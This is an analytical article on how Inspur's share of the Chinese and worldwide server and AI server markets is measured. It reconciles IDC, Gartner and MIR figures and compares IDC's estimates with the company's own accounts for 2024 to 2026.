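# Inspur's share of the AI server market in China and worldwide

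## Inspur and how server market shares are counted

Inspur is a Chinese company based in Jinan, Shandong province, that makes servers, the data-centre computers that provide services to other machines over a network. Its shares have traded in Shenzhen since June 2000. Its products include AI servers, which train or run AI models. These usually contain several accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend that do AI arithmetic much faster than an ordinary processor. Inspur also sells storage systems and network switches, but servers brought in 93.82% of its 164.8 billion yuan of revenue in 2025, according to its annual report, 浪潮信息's *2025 年年度报告* (2026). Its reputation as China's leading AI server vendor, and as one of the world's largest server makers, rests on market share figures from two research firms, IDC and Gartner.

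The parent company, Inspur Group, is state-owned. It held 32.12% of the listed company at the end of 2025, when no other shareholder had more than 2.5%. The listed company has kept its Chinese name, usually shortened to 浪潮信息 ("Inspur Information"), but in August 2023 it amended its articles to change its English name from Inspur Electronic Information Industry Co., Ltd. to IEIT SYSTEMS Co., Ltd. (IEIT Systems, 2023). The company appears as Inspur Electronics in Gartner's 2018 tables, as Inspur Information in its own English press releases of 2021 and 2022, and as IEIT Systems in IDC's current rankings.

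Inspur designs and assembles servers using chips it buys from other companies. Its servers use x86 and ARM processors, and one 2025 system connects 64 Chinese AI chips. Five suppliers, which Inspur does not name, accounted for 74.01% of its purchases that year. For every 100 yuan of server sales in 2025, Inspur booked about 95.5 yuan of costs. A research firm that measures market share by revenue counts the full price of each server, including the chips and memory Inspur bought. If memory prices rise and Inspur passes the increase on to customers, its revenue rises even if it sells no more servers.

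### The fraction and what goes into it

The formula is simple:

market share = vendor's sales ÷ all sales in the market × 100%

*Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) puts Inspur's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at $4.0 billion, or 2.4% of the $166.3 billion world total. The difficulties lie in deciding which revenue to count as Inspur's and which to include in the market total.

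Server sales can mean revenue or units shipped, and the two sometimes move in opposite directions. *Market Share*, a Gartner study (Kim, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), estimated that worldwide server shipments fell 1.5% from a year earlier in the second quarter of 2025, to 2.94 million, while vendor revenue rose 89.9% because the average price rose 92.8%. Gartner's analysts attributed the price rise to a 48% increase in demand for "AI-optimized servers", which their free summary does not define.

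According to IDC, the average server with GPUs cost nearly $170,200 in the second quarter of 2026, and the average server without an accelerator cost nearly $13,000. A GPU server therefore counted as much as thirteen ordinary servers in a ranking by revenue but only as one in a ranking by shipments. Inspur's own revenue and unit sales also diverged in 2024, when revenue grew by 74.24% and unit sales by 0.14%, according to 浪潮信息's *2024 年年度报告* (2025). Its revenue per unit sold rose from about 52,000 yuan in 2023 to about 126,000 yuan in 2025.

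No rule of thumb converts between revenue share and shipment share. Gartner (2018) put Inspur at 7.1% of world server revenue and 6.6% of shipments for the first quarter of 2018. For the third quarter, IDC put its shipment share above its revenue share, at 9.0% and 7.3%.

Geography makes an even larger difference. China accounted for $26.4 billion of server revenue in the second quarter of 2026, about 16% of the world total, compared with 67.4% for the United States. A vendor with a third of the Chinese market and no sales elsewhere would have had about 5% of the world market. Inspur earned 29.7% of its revenue abroad in 2024, and its foreign sales count towards its world share but not its Chinese share.

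The AI server market is narrower still, and its definition varies. IDC's *Worldwide AI Server and Storage Infrastructure Market Shares, 2021*, whose subtitle has Inspur taking the lead, covers an $18.8 billion market that includes storage as well as servers, so a share of it is not a share of AI servers alone.

Inspur's share also depends on the period measured, because its sales vary widely from quarter to quarter. In 2024 its third-quarter revenue was more than twice that of its first quarter. IDC put its world share at 6.6% in the third quarter of 2024, as Seminara and Fernandez (2025) reported, and at 4.7% in the fourth. A full-year figure is safer where one exists, because a company can choose to cite a quarter that flatters it.

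### How IDC draws its categories

IDC measures "vendor revenue", the money that server vendors take in for new systems and upgrades, whether they sell directly or through dealers. This includes processors, memory, internal and external disks and bundled software. IDC also tracks a separate measure called "value", which is easy to confuse with vendor revenue. IDC's free page *Servers Market Insights* (2026) gives a forecast of $685.1 billion in vendor revenue for 2026 in its text, and $701.6 billion in value in the table below.

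IDC divides the server market into three groups. GPU servers brought in $87.4 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. "Other accelerated" servers, which contain programmable chips (FPGAs) or chips built for one purpose (ASICs), brought in $27.5 billion. Non-accelerated servers brought in the remaining $51 billion or so.

Seminara and Fernandez (2026), in *Worldwide Server Market finished 2025 with an all-time record of 444 billion*, explained that IDC counts a server as non-accelerated if the buyer gets the accelerators directly from the chip vendor and installs them. Suppose an internet company buys a thousand accelerator cards from a chipmaker and the servers to hold them from Inspur. The servers would add nothing to Inspur's accelerated sales, even though they will be used to train AI models, and Inspur's revenue would exclude the price of the cards. If the company had ordered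 finished machines from Inspur instead, Inspur's share would have been higher in both the accelerated category and the whole market. IDC's free releases contain no estimate of how common such purchases are, so the size of the distortion is unknown.

The largest line in IDC's world table, ODM Direct, combines the sales of several companies. An original design manufacturer, or ODM, designs and builds hardware for other firms, and some ODMs sell directly to large cloud companies with no server brand in between. IDC first listed these direct sales separately in 2013. The Register's *Branded server vendors* (2013) named Quanta, Wistron/Wiwynn, Inventec and Compal among the manufacturers included. ODM Direct sales of servers and storage were $21.2 billion in 2019, according to IDC's *Worldwide 2019 Enterprise ODM Direct Infrastructure Market Value Surpasses $21B* (2020). In the second quarter of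 2026, ODM Direct server revenue was $89.7 billion, or 53.9% of all server revenue.

IDC includes ODM Direct sales in the market total it uses to calculate each vendor's share, but its published ranking leaves out the individual manufacturers. Inspur's fifth place that quarter therefore means fifth among the vendors that IDC lists by name. Any contract manufacturer with more than about 4.5% of ODM Direct sales sold more than Inspur did. Gartner's 2018 tables had no ODM Direct line, only an "Others" line with 51.0% of shipments.

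Inspur falls on the branded side of this division, although much of its work resembles an ODM's. It designs servers jointly with large customers, and customised orders make up more than 95% of its business, according to its 2024 annual report. Some of these customers also buy from ODMs. CRN's *Cloud Providers Bought $21B In Servers And Storage From ODMs* listed Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent among the top buyers of 2019. When one of them moves an order from Inspur to an ODM, Inspur's share falls even though the customer buys the same number of servers.

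IDC has also changed which sales it counts as Inspur's. Inspur and IBM had a joint venture, Inspur Power Systems, and from the third quarter of 2018 IDC reported Inspur and the venture as one vendor, "Inspur/Inspur Power Systems". (It had treated HPE and its Chinese partner New H3C the same way since 2016.) StorageReview noted that Inspur's revenue share went from 4.8% to 7.3% in a single quarter. IDC said the venture had contributed to the growth but did not publish its sales separately, so readers cannot subtract them. IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Grew 19.8% Year Over Year*, on the second quarter of 2020, still used the combined entry. IDC's 2026 tables list the company as "IEIT Systems", with no note about a joint venture. A chart of Inspur's share from 2017 to 2026 needs a break at 2018 and probably another later.

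In 2018 and 2020, IDC declared a statistical tie in its rankings when two vendors' market shares were within one percentage point of each other. By March 2026 the limit was 0.1 percentage points, so a tie for third place is now much harder to get than it was in 2018.

### Who publishes what

IDC publishes a free quarterly release with the revenue and market share of the world's five largest named server vendors. In 2018 and 2020 it also included a table of shipments. The releases of March and September 2026 have no such table, and neither ranks vendors of accelerated servers. IDC sells its full definitions, including the rules for attributing revenue to vendors, in a 14-page document for $7,500.

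In 2018, Gartner's vendor tables for server revenue and shipments were free to read. For the second quarter of 2025, Gartner made only a two-sentence summary public and reserved the vendor figures for clients. The public now gets Gartner's numbers for Inspur mostly from Inspur, which chooses which figures to release and how to describe them. In July 2022, Inspur Information cited Gartner for a "worldwide market share of 10.4%" without saying whether this was a share of revenue or of shipments. Inspur's 2024 annual report ranks the company second in the world and first in China for servers, jointly crediting "Gartner, IDC", but doesn't give a percentage or say whether the ranking is by revenue or shipments.

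IDC and Gartner do not measure the same market, so merging their figures in this way hides a difference between them. For the third quarter of 2018, IDC counted 3.16 million servers worth $23.4 billion. Gartner's totals, reported in PR Newswire's *Gartner* (2019), were 3.18 million servers and $19.39 billion. The server counts were almost the same, but IDC's revenue total was about a fifth higher.

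A correction from 2021 shows how easily the sources get mixed up. On 17 December, Inspur announced that it had remained the second-largest server vendor in the third quarter. In the original release, preserved in My TechDecisions' *Inspur Information Remains 2nd Largest Server Vendor in Q3 2021* (2021), Inspur cited IDC for its 10% share of shipments in a market of 3.376 million servers and $24.68 billion. By 28 December, when My TechDecisions posted the new version, Inspur had replaced the release "due to multiple revisions" (Inspur Information, 2021). The new version kept the headline but cited Gartner, with a share of 11.3% and a market of 3.14 million servers and $23.85 billion.

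The first version implies shipments of about 338,000 servers and the second, published eleven days later, about 355,000, although the sales being counted were the same. If the 10% was rounded from 10.5%, the two firms' figures for Inspur's shipments were almost identical, and the higher share came entirely from Gartner's smaller estimate of the total market. Inspur also removed IDC's name from the rest of the text, including a mention of a study the two had published together. In both versions, revenue from multi-node servers, which pack several computers into one chassis, grew 36.9%. A reader of the second version cannot tell whether that figure is Gartner's or was left over from IDC.

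Inspur and IDC still publish reports together, most recently one on China's AI computing power in 2025. This collaboration is a reason to look for IDC's own table before relying on a joint publication or a press release, though it is not evidence that IDC favours Inspur in its rankings.

### A checklist for any claim about Inspur's share

- Look for the quarter or year that the figure covers, which may be long before the date of the announcement.
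- Check whether it is a share of revenue or of shipments. If the claim leaves this out, do not compare the figure with any other.
- Establish the market: China or the world, and all servers, accelerated servers or AI servers with storage.
- See how the table handles ODM Direct and, for figures from 2018 onwards, the joint venture with IBM.
- Trace the number to IDC or Gartner, note whether it comes from the firm's own publication or from Inspur's account of it, and never join the two firms' figures into one series.
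- For a rank, find the percentages behind it. Second place can mean a tenth of the market or much less.

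## Checking Inspur's lead in China's AI server market

Two research firms ranked AI server vendors in China for the first half of 2025, and both put Inspur first. They disagreed on second and third place, and IDC published only a combined share for the leaders, so the size of Inspur's lead is much less certain than its rank. According to IDC, the Chinese server market has since grown quickly while Inspur's worldwide sales have fallen.

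### What IDC's ranking allows

IDC valued China's market for accelerated servers at $16 billion in the first half of 2025. The top three companies by revenue were Inspur, H3C and Lenovo, with nearly 50% of the market between them. The top three by number of servers, with about 43% between them, were Inspur, H3C and Nettrix, a smaller Chinese server maker also known as Ningchang.

A combined share still sets limits on the leader's share. If three vendors together have 50% of a market, the leader has about 17% if they are almost level and almost 50% if the other two are very small. Inspur's share of revenue therefore lay between about 17% and 50%, and by the same reasoning its share of shipments lay between about 14% and 43%. Its lead over H3C may have been anywhere from a fraction of a percentage point to thirty points.

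The change in third place shows that Lenovo's accelerated servers were more expensive on average than Nettrix's, because Lenovo took at least as much revenue while selling no more servers. Inspur came first by both revenue and servers sold, so its rank doesn't show how its prices compared.

IDC's vendor shares for the whole of 2025 and for the first half of 2026 do not appear to be public. The IDC figures for China that the press reported for those periods are for chipmakers. Inspur (浪潮信息) listed no ranking for AI servers in its own account of 2024. Alongside its first place for servers, it claimed first place in China for storage capacity, liquid-cooled servers and, in the first half of the year, edge servers (machines placed close to where data is produced).

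### MIR's figures for the same half-year

前瞻网's *【行业深度】洞察2026* reported each leading vendor's share of sales value, using figures from MIR, a Chinese market research firm. The vendors include ZTE, best known for telecoms equipment, and xFusion, a server maker that once belonged to Huawei.

| Place, first half of 2025 | IDC, by revenue | MIR, by sales value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inspur | Inspur, 32.0% |
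| 2 | H3C | ZTE, 15.0% |
| 3 | Lenovo | xFusion, 12.2% |
| 4 | not public | H3C, 12.0% |
| 5 | not public | Huawei, 10.6% |
| Top three together | nearly 50% | 59.2% |

MIR's 32.0% falls inside IDC's range for Inspur, but the two sets of figures cannot both be right about the same market. If Inspur had 32% of IDC's market, H3C and Lenovo had at most 18% between them, and Lenovo, the smaller of the two, had at most 9%. ZTE, xFusion and Huawei all ranked below Lenovo in IDC's count, so each would have had less than 9%, but MIR gives all three more than 10%. If ZTE had the 15% MIR gives it, H3C and Lenovo would each need more than 15% to rank above it, which would leave Inspur with less than 20% rather than 32%.

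Different definitions could explain the conflict. IDC's category requires an accelerator installed before sale. 前瞻网 describes an AI server as a high-performance computer designed for AI applications, and does not say which servers MIR counts. In 2024, for example, Inspur launched the NF8260G7, which it calls an "AI general-purpose server" and which runs a model with a hundred billion parameters on four ordinary processors. It fits 前瞻网's description but not IDC's category, because it has no accelerator.

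The two firms may also treat particular vendors differently. 前瞻网 sorts the industry into three tiers, with only Inspur in the first and Huawei, H3C, xFusion and ZTE in the second. It omits Lenovo and Nettrix, although IDC ranked each of them third on one measure. Without MIR's rules for crediting sales to vendors, it is impossible to tell whether most of the gap comes from definitions, vendor coverage or estimation error. Inspur's first place is the safest finding because none of these differences changes it.

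### The ceilings set by Inspur's revenue

Inspur's sales in China cannot exceed its sales in the whole world. Dividing its worldwide revenue by the value of the Chinese server market therefore gives a ceiling on its share of that market:

ceiling = Inspur's worldwide revenue ÷ all server sales in China × 100%

*Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion in the First Quarter* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) puts Inspur's revenue at $4.0 billion and the Chinese server market at $19.2 billion for the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, Inspur's revenue was again $4.0 billion, and the Chinese market reached $26.4 billion. Inspur's revenue for the half-year was therefore $8.0 billion, compared with $45.6 billion for the Chinese market, so its share of all servers sold in China was at most 17.6%.

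IDC published growth rates with these figures, so the same calculation can be made for a year earlier. The Chinese market was then worth about $33.1 billion and Inspur's worldwide revenue was $8.7 billion, so Inspur's share of that market was at most about 26%.

Inspur probably lost share in China, although the lower ceiling alone does not prove it, because Inspur could have sold less abroad and more at home. Inspur earned 70.3% of its revenue in China in 2024. If the proportion was the same in the first half of 2025, its Chinese sales were about $6.1 billion. To keep its share of a market that grew by 38%, it would have needed about $8.4 billion a year later, more than IDC credits it with worldwide. It could have avoided losing share only if it already depended much more on foreign customers by early 2025.

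Inspur's accounts and an industry body's figures give a separate ceiling on its share. *年销超4600亿元 中国服务器产业强劲增长* (邓 and 黄, 2026) reported that the China Computer Industry Association counted 4.73 million servers worth 466.3 billion yuan in 2025. Inspur's revenue that year was 164.8 billion yuan, or 35% of that value. Excluding revenue from products other than servers lowers the ceiling to 33%.

Both percentages include foreign sales, but these can be removed for 2024. Inspur's domestic revenue that year was 80.7 billion yuan. The 55.3% growth that the association reported for 2025 implies a market of about 300 billion yuan in 2024. If the association counts only sales within China, Inspur's share of all servers sold there in 2024 was therefore at most about 27%. With foreign sales included, the upper limit fell from 38% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, because Inspur's revenue grew by about 44%, more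 slowly than the market.

The association's figures produce higher ceilings than IDC's, partly because IDC's revenue for Inspur does not match the company's accounts.

### From all servers to AI servers

These ceilings apply to all servers. A vendor's share of the whole market is an average of its share of AI servers and its share of ordinary ones, weighted by the value of each:

share of all servers = *w* × share of AI servers + (1 − *w*) × share of ordinary servers

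*w* is the fraction of the market's value that AI servers make up. The association put it at 54% in 2025. *报告：中国算力总规模世界第二，五大细分赛道增势明确* (宋, 2026) reported that AI server sales rose by 83.4% to 253.0 billion yuan and overtook sales of general-purpose servers for the first time. The 761,000 AI servers sold for an average of about 332,000 yuan each, compared with about 54,000 yuan for a general-purpose server. The association includes servers for training, servers for inference (running a finished model) and "supernodes", which link many accelerators to work as one machine. IDC's accelerated category made up about 48% of its Chinese total in the first half of 2025, so the two sources agree fairly well on *w* even though their definitions differ.

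This calculation uses one half for *w* and 17.6% for Inspur's share of all servers, which is the ceiling for the first half of 2026. Inspur's share of AI servers would have been 35% if it had sold no ordinary servers in China, or about 20% if it had 15% of ordinary servers. The 35% figure also requires Inspur to have sold nothing abroad, so its actual share that half-year was probably well below 35%, at least on IDC's revenue figures.

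MIR's estimate of a 32% share for Inspur in the first half of 2025 is hard to reconcile with IDC's market size for the same reason. A 32% share of $16 billion is $5.1 billion. Inspur's sales in China were about $6.1 billion, which would leave $1.0 billion for ordinary servers, or 6% of a market worth about $17 billion. This is implausibly little, because Inspur sold 1.26 million servers in 2024, and most must have been ordinary ones since the average price was about 91,000 yuan. MIR probably either measured a smaller market than IDC or credited Inspur with more revenue.

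前瞻网 estimates from preliminary figures that AI servers bring in about 35% of Inspur's revenue, but it doesn't state the period. Applying that share to IDC's figure of $8.7 billion for Inspur in the first half of 2025 gives about $3.1 billion. That would be 19% of IDC's accelerated market even if Inspur had sold all of those servers in China. This calculation is rough, like the previous one, and also places Inspur nearer the bottom of IDC's range of 17% to 50% than the top.

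| Period | Market in China | Inspur's share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | All servers, by revenue | at most about 27% | Inspur's domestic revenue, association's market |
| First half of 2025 | Accelerated servers, by revenue | about 17% to 50% | IDC's combined share for three vendors |
| First half of 2025 | Accelerated servers, by shipments | about 14% to 43% | IDC's combined share for three vendors |
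| First half of 2025 | AI servers, by sales value | 32.0% | MIR |
| First half of 2025 | All servers, by revenue | at most about 26% | IDC |
| 2025 | All servers, by revenue | at most about 35% | Inspur's worldwide revenue, association's market |
| First half of 2026 | All servers, by revenue | at most 17.6% | IDC |

### Chipmakers' shares are a different measure

News reports often give shares of China's "AI server market" that are actually chipmakers' shares of AI chips. If a customer buys an Inspur server containing eight Nvidia GPUs, eight cards count toward Nvidia's total in a chip ranking, and one machine counts toward Inspur's in a server ranking. Nvidia's share can therefore fall sharply without Inspur losing orders, as long as Inspur installs other chips instead.

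Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), based on an IDC report seen by Reuters, refers to the "AI accelerator server market", but its figures count accelerator cards. Chipmakers shipped about 4 million cards in China in 2025. Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million (55%), and its US rival AMD shipped 4%. Chinese makers shipped 1.65 million (41%), roughly half of which came from Huawei. The next largest Chinese supplier was Alibaba's chip design unit, T-Head, with about 265,000 cards.

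In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell further, to 34%, and Huawei's reached 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 cards, 44% fewer than a year earlier, as US export controls limited its supply, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Nine of the eleven Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks shipped more than they had a year earlier. The shares imply a total of about 2 million cards, the same pace as in 2025, so Chinese makers were replacing Nvidia while total shipments hardly grew.

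TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, sees the same shift but gives foreign suppliers much less of the market. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported its figures:

| Source of the chips | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign suppliers | 34% | 21% |
| Chinese chip suppliers | 46% | 56% |
| Chinese internet companies' own designs | 20% | 23% |

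IDC's 2025 figures for Nvidia and AMD add up to 59%, while TrendForce's figure for all foreign suppliers is 34%. TrendForce counts internet companies' own chips separately, but that doesn't explain the gap, because IDC includes those chips in the Chinese makers' 41%. One firm may be counting cards and the other servers, sorted by the chips inside them, but the news reports don't make this clear. IDC also has a 34% figure, but it covers Nvidia alone in the first half of 2026.

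### Whether Chinese chips threaten Inspur

Most Chinese chipmakers are potential suppliers to Inspur. T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon together shipped 19% of the cards in the first half of 2026, and none of them is among MIR's five leading server vendors. Presumably most of their cards go into servers that other companies build. Official pressure to buy Chinese chips is not evidence against Inspur's lead, since Inspur is a state-owned Chinese company and can put those chips in its servers.

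Huawei is a more serious rival because it sells complete servers, which customers can buy instead of Inspur's. Its share of cards rose from about 20% in 2025 to 28% in the first half of 2026. Other makers still shipped about 1.4 million cards in those six months, compared with an average of 1.6 million per half-year in 2025. By this measure, the supply of cards that Inspur could use without Huawei's cooperation shrank by roughly a tenth.

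Some of Huawei's chips may also reach customers in other companies' servers. MIR put Huawei's share of AI server sales at 10.6% in the first half of 2025, about half its share of cards for the year. This is only weak evidence, because the two shares use different units and cover different periods.

Inspur has prepared for a market with many kinds of chips. Besides building the 2025 system that connects 64 Chinese AI chips, it says it led the work on OAM, an open specification for accelerator modules that lets one server design take modules from different makers. Its software platform for companies building AI applications supports more than 20 types of processor and accelerator, which is meant to make it cheaper to move a model from one chip to another. These product descriptions come from Inspur itself. Its 2024 annual report doesn't list revenue from AI servers separately, let alone from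 those with Chinese chips, so it doesn't show how well they sell.

Inspur's five largest suppliers accounted for 83.2% of its purchases in 2024 and 74.0% in 2025. This is weak evidence that Inspur is using a wider range of chips, because a change in what it paid for memory or other parts could also explain the drop.

The internet companies' own chips can also reduce Inspur's measured share. Alibaba, for example, can order servers from Inspur and install its own T-Head accelerators in them. IDC would then count the machines as ordinary servers, without the value of the cards. Inspur could build as many servers for AI work as before and still lose share in both the accelerated category and the whole market. This may explain part of the fall in its ceiling between 2025 and 2026.

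## Checking Inspur's rank among the world's server makers

Inspur had about a tenth of the world server market in the early 2020s and ranked second or third. IDC's latest ranking, for the second quarter of 2026, puts it fifth with 2.4%. Inspur's own accounts show much higher server sales for that quarter than IDC does. Its share fell over the first half of 2026 on either set of figures, but Inspur's accounts imply a smaller fall.

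### The rise to a tenth of the market

IDC put Inspur's share of world server revenue at 7.0% in 2019. For the second quarter of 2020, IDC gave it 10.5% of revenue and 11.1% of shipments, which placed it third behind HPE and Dell on both measures. These figures include Inspur's joint venture with IBM.

Inspur's revenue grew by 77.0% in a year, to $2.5 billion. The Chinese market grew by 39.8% over the same period and the world market by 19.8%. If Inspur had grown only as fast as the Chinese market, its world share would have risen from 7.1% to about 8.3%. Its share rose a further 2.2 points because it outgrew its home market.

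Gartner ranked Inspur second in the world in the first quarter of 2022, with 10.4%. Inspur did not give the unit for this figure, so it cannot be used to extend IDC's series, but it suggests that Inspur still had about a tenth of the market.

### IDC's figures from 2024 to 2026

The table combines four IDC releases. The last column excludes ODM Direct from the market total, so it shows Inspur's share of what the remaining vendors sold.

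| Quarter | Inspur's revenue | World share | Rank among named vendors | ODM Direct's share | Inspur's share without ODM Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | $4.63 billion | 6.6% | 3 | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| Q4 2024 | $3.88 billion | 4.7% | 4 | 50.5% | 9.5% |
| Q1 2025 | $4.31 billion | 4.6% | 2 | 64.1% | 12.8% |
| Q2 2025 | $4.36 billion | 4.0% | 3 | 60.6% | 10.1% |
| Q3 2025 | $4.14 billion | 3.7% | 3, tied with Lenovo | 59.4% | 9.1% |
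| Q4 2025 | $5.19 billion | 4.1% | 3, tied with Lenovo | 53.2% | 8.8% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.01 billion | 3.3% | 4 | 50.2% | 6.6% |
| Q2 2026 | $4.00 billion | 2.4% | 5 | 53.9% | 5.2% |

IDC published the ranks from the third quarter of 2025 onwards. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Increased 61% During the Third Quarter of 2025* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2025) reported Inspur's first tie with Lenovo, and *Worldwide Server Market finished 2025 with an all-time record* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) reported the second. The earlier ranks come from the year-ago figures in the same releases, so they compare only the five vendors each release lists. Inspur and Lenovo were also 0.1 points apart in the fourth quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, which IDC would now call a tie.

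IDC revises its past figures. In March 2026 it valued the 2025 world market at $444.1 billion, while the four quarterly figures used here add up to $441.2 billion. The difference is too small to matter for Inspur's 2025 share, which works out at about 4.1%.

A server maker can rise in rank while its market share falls. Inspur moved from fourth place to second between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, although its share slipped from 4.7% to 4.6%. Only about $240 million separated second place from fourth. In Gartner's 2022 ranking, the second-place maker held 10.4% of the market, more than twice Inspur's share in the first quarter of 2025.

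These figures also cast doubt on the claim in Inspur's 2024 annual report that it ranked second in the world for servers. By revenue, IDC's figures put it third and then fourth in the second half of that year, when Supermicro, a US server maker, outsold it by $1.7 billion. The claim may be based on shipments or on Gartner's estimates.

A ranking by shipments can differ a lot from one by revenue. 证券时报's *IDC：联想首次登顶全球x86服务器出货量第一* reported that Lenovo shipped 286,000 x86 servers in the second quarter of 2026, the most of any vendor in IDC's count. Lenovo ranked third by revenue, with well under half of Dell's.

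### Two different causes of decline

Inspur's world share fell by two points between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025 because ODM Direct sales nearly doubled, from $31.5 billion to $60.3 billion. Its share of the market without ODM Direct rose from 12.1% to 12.8%, so it was keeping up with other brands.

Growth in ODM Direct cannot explain Inspur's later decline. ODM Direct's share of the market fell from 64.1% in the first quarter of 2025 to 53.9% in the second quarter of 2026, leaving more for named vendors. Excluding ODM Direct, Inspur's share of the market fell by more than half over the same period, to 5.2%.

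Both causes contributed to the decline since 2020. In the second quarter of that year, ODM Direct had 28.8% of the market and Inspur had 14.8% of the rest, which gave Inspur 10.5% of the world market. If Inspur had kept its 14.8% of the rest, the growth of ODM Direct would have cut its world share to 5.8% by the second quarter of 2025. Its actual share that quarter was 4.0%. The comparison is approximate because the 2020 figure includes the joint venture and the 2025 figure may not.

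### The fall between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026

According to Stolarski and colleagues, Inspur's revenue fell by 8.1% over these twelve months, while the world market grew by 52.0% and China's by 43.4%. Inspur lost world share mostly because the market grew. Even with the same revenue as a year earlier, its share would have dropped from 4.0% to 2.6%.

Inspur sells mainly in China, so it would probably have lost some share even if it had kept up with its home market:

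$4.36 billion × 1.434 ÷ $166.3 billion = 3.8%

Faster growth outside China therefore explains about 0.2 points of the 1.6-point loss. Inspur lost the other 1.4 points because its sales did not keep pace with the Chinese market. To keep pace, it would have needed about $6.2 billion of revenue, $2.2 billion more than IDC recorded. Inspur made about 30% of its sales abroad in 2024, but its share would still have been about 3.8% if its domestic sales had grown with China's market and its foreign sales with the rest of the world's.

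Dell, Supermicro, Lenovo and HPE all grew faster than Inspur. Dell's quarterly revenue rose by $13.9 billion in a year, more than three times Inspur's total. IDC attributed Dell's growth to record orders for AI servers. HPE, which was behind Inspur in the first quarter of 2026, grew 46.0% and overtook it.

IDC's figure for Inspur, an 8.1% fall in revenue, is more striking because server prices were rising. World shipments grew by 15.4%, so the average server sold for about 32% more than a year earlier. If Inspur's prices had risen at that rate, the fall in revenue would mean it sold about 30% fewer servers. It may have sold a cheaper mix of machines instead, but its accounts show neither a sharp fall in volume nor any fall in revenue.

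### IDC's figures against Inspur's accounts

Inspur's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 48.9 billion yuan, according to 文 (2026), in *未延续第二季度599%增速！服务器龙头浪潮信息Q3净利同比增43%，单季营收、净利环比也下滑*. That was up 47% from a year earlier, whereas IDC reports a fall of 8.1%. For the first half of the year, Inspur reported revenue of 84.4 billion yuan in its half-year report, up 5.2%, while IDC's figures for the two quarters add up to $8.0 billion, down 7.6%.

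The exchange rate cannot explain the difference. Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (August 2026) converted a Chinese chipmaker's revenue at about 6.75 yuan to the dollar. At that rate, Inspur's half-year revenue was $12.5 billion, and at 7 yuan it would have been $12.1 billion. Inspur's accounts would match IDC's total only at about 10.5 yuan to the dollar.

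Sales of storage, switches and other products explain a small part of the gap. Servers brought in 92.51% of revenue in the first half of 2026, so the other products brought in about $0.9 billion. The table below excludes those products from every quarter, using servers' share of full-year revenue for the 2025 quarters and their share of first-half revenue for the 2026 quarters. It converts yuan at 7.2 to the dollar for 2025, roughly that year's average rate, and at 6.75 for 2026.

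| Quarter | Inspur's total revenue | Server revenue from the accounts | IDC's figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 46.9 billion yuan | about $6.1 billion | $4.3 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Q2 2025 | 33.3 billion yuan | about $4.3 billion | $4.4 billion | almost none |
| Q3 2025 | 40.5 billion yuan | about $5.3 billion | $4.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Q4 2025 | 44.1 billion yuan | about $5.7 billion | $5.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
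| Q1 2026 | 35.5 billion yuan | about $4.9 billion | $4.0 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Q2 2026 | 48.9 billion yuan | about $6.7 billion | $4.0 billion | $2.7 billion |

Over the six quarters, IDC's figures for Inspur add up to $26.0 billion, and the company's accounts add up to about $33.0 billion. The gap varies too much to come from a fixed difference in definitions. It almost vanished in the second quarter of 2025, Inspur's weakest in the table, and was largest in Inspur's two strongest quarters.

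The quarterly growth rates therefore differ partly because of the starting point. Inspur's 47% growth is from a very weak quarter to a very strong one. A quarter earlier, Inspur's revenue was 24% lower than in the first quarter of 2025 according to the accounts, and 7.0% lower according to IDC.

#### Timing

Inspur and IDC may assign the same sale to different quarters. IDC might, for example, count a server when it leaves the factory, while Inspur might wait until the customer accepts it, though neither practice is documented here. Inspur's accounts show that payment, production and revenue can fall in different periods. In its 2025 annual report, 浪潮信息 listed year-end customer prepayments of 19.5 billion yuan, up from 11.3 billion a year earlier. Its stock of finished units doubled from 46,741 to 94,645.

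Timing could explain much of the gap in a single quarter, but probably not the $7 billion that builds up over six. A sale that IDC moves out of one quarter should appear in another. IDC's figure should therefore sometimes be well above Inspur's, but it never was in these six quarters.

Inspur's third-quarter revenue was 44.95 billion yuan, up 11% from a year earlier but down 8% from the second quarter. IDC had not published its third-quarter figures by early December 2026. If they show a sharp rise for Inspur despite the fall in its accounts, some of the missing second-quarter revenue was probably only delayed.

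#### Chips that customers supply

Some customers may buy accelerators themselves and have Inspur put them into servers. If Inspur charges only for its own parts and work, its revenue leaves out the price of the chips, as IDC's figures may, so this arrangement creates no gap between the two. But if Inspur buys the chips from the customer, sells them back inside the finished server and books their full price as revenue, while IDC excludes it, Inspur's revenue will be higher than IDC's figure. Separate sales of accelerator cards or memory could have the same effect if Inspur books them as server revenue.

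This explanation fits the table, because a few large orders for AI servers could lift Inspur's revenue in some quarters and hardly affect others. Inspur Information (浪潮信息) attributed the 165% rise in its first-quarter 2025 revenue to customer demand and higher server sales, so the large gap that quarter did not come from a surge in storage or switches. Inspur's thin margin on servers is also consistent with passing on expensive parts at little profit.

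Neither fact proves that the arrangement exists. IDC's public definitions do not cover chips that a customer buys and Inspur installs, and Inspur's annual report gives one figure for all server revenue, without separating complete machines from parts.

#### Servers counted under other names

IDC could also be crediting some of Inspur's servers to another vendor or to ODM Direct. It changed what it counts as Inspur's sales once before, for Inspur's joint venture with IBM, but it has not said that it credits any of Inspur's current sales to others.

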